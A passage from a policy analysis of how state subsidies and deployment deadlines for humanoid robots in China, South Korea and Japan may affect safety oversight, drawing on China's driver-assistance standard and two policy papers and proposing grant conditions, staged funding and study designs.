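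Central state firms have less freedom than private customers to turn down a humanoid whose safety they doubt and wait for a better model, because they have a quota set by SASAC, the commission that supervises them. Xinhua reported in *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) that these firms formed an embodied AI consortium in February 2026 with private companies, universities and research institutes, under SASAC's guidance. The consortium may help the firms pass safety complaints to suppliers, but it also gives them a stake in the robots' success.

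A similar problem arises when one ministry sets both the target and the rules. China's campaign gives successful firms preference in standards work. If the firms with the most robots get the most influence, limits on speed and force will depend on the companies that would have to redesign the most machines under stricter limits.

Trial exemptions weaken checks openly. South Korea relaxed its rules to allow the 20 humanoids in its factories. A firm that rebuilds a production line around such robots will have a strong reason to ask for a permanent rule change, whatever the trial has shown. But exemptions can lead to a proper rule, as they did for South Korea's delivery robots.

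The best evidence on how price wars affect safety checks comes from the car industry. In July 2026 China's industry ministry told major carmakers to resist "irrational competition", strengthen testing, and look for weaknesses in reliability, durability and the testing of new technology, including at their suppliers (中国信息报, *工业和信息化部部署开展汽车产品安全风险隐患排查*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026) reported that China was tightening its rules to stop companies from rushing electric and other new energy cars to market with too little real-world testing. Neither report measures how much carmakers cut their testing, but the ministry raised competition and testing at the same meeting, which suggests that it sees a connection. Humanoid makers, many of them selling near-identical products, face similar pressure.

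Rivalry between countries adds to the time pressure. IVA argues that East Asian governments cite competition as a reason to adopt robots quickly and put off dealing with problems, instead of planning phased rollouts. This description fits China's six-month campaign better than Japan's phased roadmaps. South Korea's largest electronics firms plan to mass-produce humanoids by 2029, so its officials may soon face pressure from domestic manufacturers as well as from Chinese competition.

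### How the same money can strengthen a check

Public money can pay for test methods that no single manufacturer would develop, as it did in Japan's care robot project. In China, provinces and state firms can use special funds and awards from the 2026 campaign to write standards as well as install robots.

The ministry's target of 100 humanoid standards by 2028 is weaker evidence. Xinhua reported that more than 100 such standards were in development or early research in China and abroad when the ministry proposed the target, so officials may be able to meet much of it with work already under way.

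The state can also withhold a subsidy from companies that don't meet its conditions. In Shanghai's Minhang district, the economic commission supports a company's purchase of another firm's new robot only if the two firms are unaffiliated and the buyer has adapted the robot and put it to use. These conditions make it harder to collect money for sham sales. Officials who can check a buyer's links to its supplier could also ask for a safety test report.

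Shared test sites help small makers that cannot afford realistic test floors. They can also improve record-keeping. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, each robot at the Beijing humanoid centre's test platform has more than 1,000 parts, each with its own identity code. If a batch of joints proved faulty, the centre could use the codes to trace the robots that contained them, but not the robots running a faulty version of an AI model.

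China's campaign notice includes other measures that could help. Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式”* (2026) reports that the notice encourages insurance for humanoids, as well as leasing and pay-per-use schemes. An insurer that has to pay for injuries has a reason to ask about testing. A factory can return a leased robot more easily than one it has bought.

Supervised trials produce safety data, but the amounts needed are large. China has opened more than 57,000 km of roads to trials of automated cars, which have covered over 220 million km, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Road deaths in the United States run at roughly 0.8 per 100 million km. One system would need to drive almost 400 million km without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. The Chinese total is lower and covers many companies' systems.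 Engineers can learn from minor failures much sooner, provided companies record them.

Makers may also want a binding rule if it replaces uncertainty. People's Daily Online's report on the new driver-assistance standard (2026) lists lower development costs and fewer trade barriers among the standard's benefits, because drafters kept it close to international rules. Large humanoid makers that want to export have the same interest in lower costs and fewer barriers.

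### Driver assistance in China

A driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road. A 2020 industry roadmap, written with ministry guidance, set a target for at least half of new cars in China to have partial or conditional automation by 2025. By mid-2026, 70% of new passenger cars had driver assistance, and more than 30% had a version that also follows a navigation route, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The earlier national standards for these systems were voluntary.

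On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 km/h in navigation-assisted mode and that the system had warned of an obstacle seconds before the crash. In April the ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and stop sending out software updates without approval. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Beijing also warned leading carmakers that it would enforce safety rules more tightly.

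The market regulator and the national standards administration approved the mandatory standard on 27 June 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027, 21 months after the crash. Cars will have to pass track and road tests, and assessors will review the maker's documents. The standard also covers data recording, how the car interacts with the driver, and user training. 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) compares it with the 2024 United Nations regulation on the same systems. The Chinese standard sets more detailed requirements for monitoring the driver and for what makers must tell buyers, and it adds track tests with pass conditions.

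China is also tightening the rules for cars with more automation. From 1 July 2027, manufacturers will have to show that these systems are as safe as human drivers and include a way to override them. Draft revisions to the road traffic law, which had their first reading in August 2026, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while a car drives itself. Drivers would remain responsible when they use only driver assistance.

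This history supports the claim that promotion weakens checks, because the ministry let the technology reach most new cars before a binding standard applied. People's Daily Online attributes the standard to uneven quality, unclear system limits and frequent accidents in which drivers misused the systems. An earlier rule might have prevented some of those accidents.

The history also supports the opposite claim. The ministry that promoted the technology organised the drafting of a demanding standard and began that work in 2024, before the Xiaomi crash. The crash therefore cannot explain why the standard exists. It may have made the text stricter, but its clearest effect was on enforcement.

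Driver assistance is weaker evidence about the effects of subsidies than about the effects of government promotion in general, because China's main national subsidies went to buyers of electric cars whether or not the cars had driver assistance. Competition between carmakers probably did more than public money to spread the feature.

### How far do cars resemble robots?

Cars and humanoid robots both increasingly rely on learned models, and makers can update both remotely. In China, the same ministry promotes both and organises their standards. The car industry also suggests how long a binding standard takes when drafters can work from voluntary standards and a UN regulation, though drafters of humanoid standards have much less to work from.

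The differences mostly make robots harder to oversee:

- A carmaker needs the ministry's approval before it can sell a new model. A humanoid maker needs no equivalent approval.
- Driver assistance has a person in the driving seat who can take over. A warehouse humanoid may have nobody watching it.
- Police attend a fatal road crash, and journalists can visit the scene. An injury in a closed factory reaches the public only if the employer, the worker or an official discloses it.

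The last difference matters most for the comparison with cars, because public concern preceded both the tighter enforcement of 2025 and the 2026 measures against rushed cars. If the public doesn't hear about robot accidents, officials will face less public pressure, and robot rules may tighten more slowly.

Regulators have an advantage with robots because there are far fewer of them than cars. China sells more than 20 million passenger cars a year, so a 70% share means over 14 million new cars with driver assistance. A mandatory humanoid standard in 2028 or 2029 could still arrive before robots become common in homes and shops.

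### Is governance lag the largest risk?

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that the main danger is the widening gap between how fast companies deploy embodied AI and how fast public institutions can observe it and respond. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, accepts that job losses could cause more direct harm, but argues that the gap matters more because it determines whether anyone notices job losses, injuries or concentrated market power early enough to limit them.

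Liu gives three reasons why robots worsen this old problem. Makers can reuse one general model across many machines, so an improvement can spread faster than sector agencies can adapt. Robots take over tasks before they eliminate whole jobs, which employment statistics don't show. And the companies that control the models may be far from the workplaces they affect, which makes it harder to assign responsibility.

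The paper then divides the lag into three parts:

| Lag | What is slow | How Liu would measure it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Officials learning where robots work and which tasks they do | Delay in reports and the share of deployments they cover | Regular standard reports from large users, integrators and platform operators |
| Institutional | Agencies acting on what they learn | Time from a verified signal to a real response | Duties for each company according to what it controls |
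| Distributive | Help reaching workers who lose income | Time from measured losses to support | Automatic funds for retraining, wage insurance and local support |

A fourth remedy is to set thresholds for reported figures that trigger action when crossed. In a warehouse, for example, officials would start a review if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu presents these numbers as untested illustrations.

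The definition of a real response is useful because it requires an agency to change an enforceable duty, open a formal review or deliver support, and excludes preliminary consultations. By this measure, China's December 2026 consultation on nine mandatory standards has not ended its institutional lag. The proposed reports would also help safety by naming the model version, the companies responsible, the site and the hours worked, most of which accident reports currently lack.

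However, governments in China, South Korea and Japan help set the pace of deployment by choosing targets and paying for robots, whereas Liu treats deployment as outside their control. These governments could narrow the gap by delaying deployment as well as by writing rules faster, but Liu's remedies don't include delay.

The car case also suggests that better information is not enough to make regulation timely. Chinese officials knew what share of new cars had driver assistance, but the binding standard came only after most new cars had it. In Liu's terms, the institutional lag was long even though the observational lag was short.

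The claim that lag is the "biggest" risk is also hard to test, because almost any harm can count as one that institutions noticed or acted on too late. Liu accepts that data on general-purpose robots at work remain thin and that the paper's historical examples, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, do not show a simple causal path. The proposed thresholds concern jobs and market power, so repeated injuries caused by a robot would not trigger a review unless officials added a threshold for injuries.

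### The gaps that Perlo and colleagues found

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, deal more directly with physical safety. They reviewed laws and standards in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom and found three main gaps in the checks on robots:

- No suitable certification process exists for robots that can move between homes, shops and public places. Cars are easier to certify because they mostly stay on roads.
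- Few reliable tests measure what these robots can do and how safely they do it.
- Rules on monitoring robots after sale are vague about who should watch them and what correcting a robot means when it acts on its own.

Perlo and colleagues propose more safety research and mandatory certification before public use. Each system would have a "model card" describing its training data, its safety test results and where it is meant to work, and governments could make it illegal to use the robot elsewhere. They also want industry standards that require "black box" recorders, clear liability rules, and plans for job losses and other social effects. For liability, they point to the United Kingdom's 2024 law on automated vehicles, which makes a designated company legally responsible when the vehicle drives itself.

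The certification proposal depends on good tests, and the paper finds that few exist. If a government required certificates immediately, it would have to keep most of these robots out of use or approve them on weak evidence. Testing bodies would also struggle with the number of models and updates. A government could avoid these problems by setting simple interim limits, such as a low speed near people and a separate certified stop, while it pays for better tests.

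The paper also overstates how strict the EU's rules are. It says third parties test whether machines meet the Machinery Regulation, but makers can assess most machines themselves, including many humanoids, so the certification gap in Europe is wider than the paper suggests. It also calls two EU record-keeping rules contradictory because one requires records to be kept for a year and the other for at least six months. A maker that keeps its records for a year satisfies both.

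Perlo and colleagues consider the objection that markets may reward makers of safe robots without new rules, as Apple has used privacy to sell its products. They expect the rush to sell to work against safety instead, and Chinese officials' complaints about cars being rushed support that view. They also accept that robots' limited batteries and range of motion reduce the danger for now, which gives regulators some time.

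The paper treats governments mainly as regulators, and none of its five proposals attaches safety conditions to grants or public purchases. For judging subsidised deadlines, this is the larger omission. The paper also leaves out East Asia, as its authors acknowledge, even though they expected China to produce some of the most comprehensive rules.

### Conditions on money, stages, budgets and regulators

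Safety conditions on grants are the quickest remedy, because a ministry can add them without a new law. Useful conditions would cover things assessors can check now, such as an independent stop, a speed limit near people, and a log of the model version. China could also add columns for physical contacts, emergency stops and injuries to its campaign reporting form, since the ministry already tracks each site. But grant conditions do not bind companies that pay for their own robots, and they do little if the funded firm also sets the pass mark.

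**Staged funding** releases money in steps as evidence accumulates. Suppose South Korea ran 200 humanoids for six months before buying 1,700, and they logged 1,000 hours each, or 200,000 in total, without an accident. By the same statistical rule as before, the full fleet could still cause up to about 50 accidents a year, compared with about 250 after a year with only the first 20 robots. But a program that pays only for a clean record gives firms a reason to hide accidents. It should pay for complete reports and make the next stage depend on what the reports show. Staged funding also works only if the government is willing to miss its deadline.

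**A fixed budget share for testing** would protect safety work from being cut when a program runs late. Two per cent of the 3.1 trillion won that South Korea proposed for physical AI in 2027 would be 62 billion won, or about 46 million dollars. At the rough industry estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 dollars per model, that would pay to test 230 to 920 models. But money alone would not quickly end the shortage of qualified engineers. The rule would also have to reserve the money for safety tests by laboratories that do not sell robots, because a program could otherwise spend it on measuring success rates and call that testing.

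Separate regulators remove the conflict between meeting targets and testing for safety, and other industries offer precedents. In the United States, one commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. In 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting aviation from the aviation regulator's duties. That regulator still let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Changing a regulator's legal duties does little if the regulator still depends on the companies it oversees for expertise.

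Evidence from robots and cars is mixed on whether separating safety regulation from industry promotion improves oversight. South Korea's labour ministry is not responsible for promoting the robot industry, but this did not prevent the guard door violation in Ansan. China's industry ministry has a strong interest in car sales, yet it organised a strict standard for driver assistance. Separation matters most when a regulator has to stop a popular program. Setting up a new regulator takes years, so grant conditions make more sense as a first step for robots due in 2026 and 2027.

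### What a study of subsidies would need

None of this evidence isolates the effect of subsidies on robot safety. Liu offers a framework, Perlo and colleagues review laws, and neither paper measures injuries. The Chinese car case has no comparison group of similar cars sold without official promotion.

Simply comparing subsidised factories with others would be misleading. Governments may choose firms that are already careful, which would make subsidies look safer than they are, or firms that do dangerous work, which would make subsidies look more harmful than they are. Subsidised firms may also report a larger share of their accidents because the state asks them for data.

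A better study could use South Korea's small-factory program, which plans more than 700 trials. If the ministry scores applications, researchers could compare factories that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. They would need to count all injuries at each factory, including those that don't involve robots, because robots can prevent injuries by taking over dangerous jobs. They would also need to know how many hours each robot worked.

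Researchers could study the effect of a deadline in China by checking whether robots installed just before the November reporting date had more accidents than robots installed at similar sites in July. They would need records of each robot's installation date, task and model version.

Injury counts alone would be too small for either study. At the earlier benchmark for conventional robots, a fleet of 10,000 would have one or two reported injuries a year. If subsidies doubled the danger, a subsidised fleet of the same size would have three or four, and chance could easily explain the difference. If near misses were 30 times as common as injuries, as in the earlier illustration, the fleets would have about 50 and 100 near misses, a difference chance would rarely produce. Researchers could then get an answer within a year, but only if subsidised and unsubsidised firms had to record and report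 near misses in the same way.
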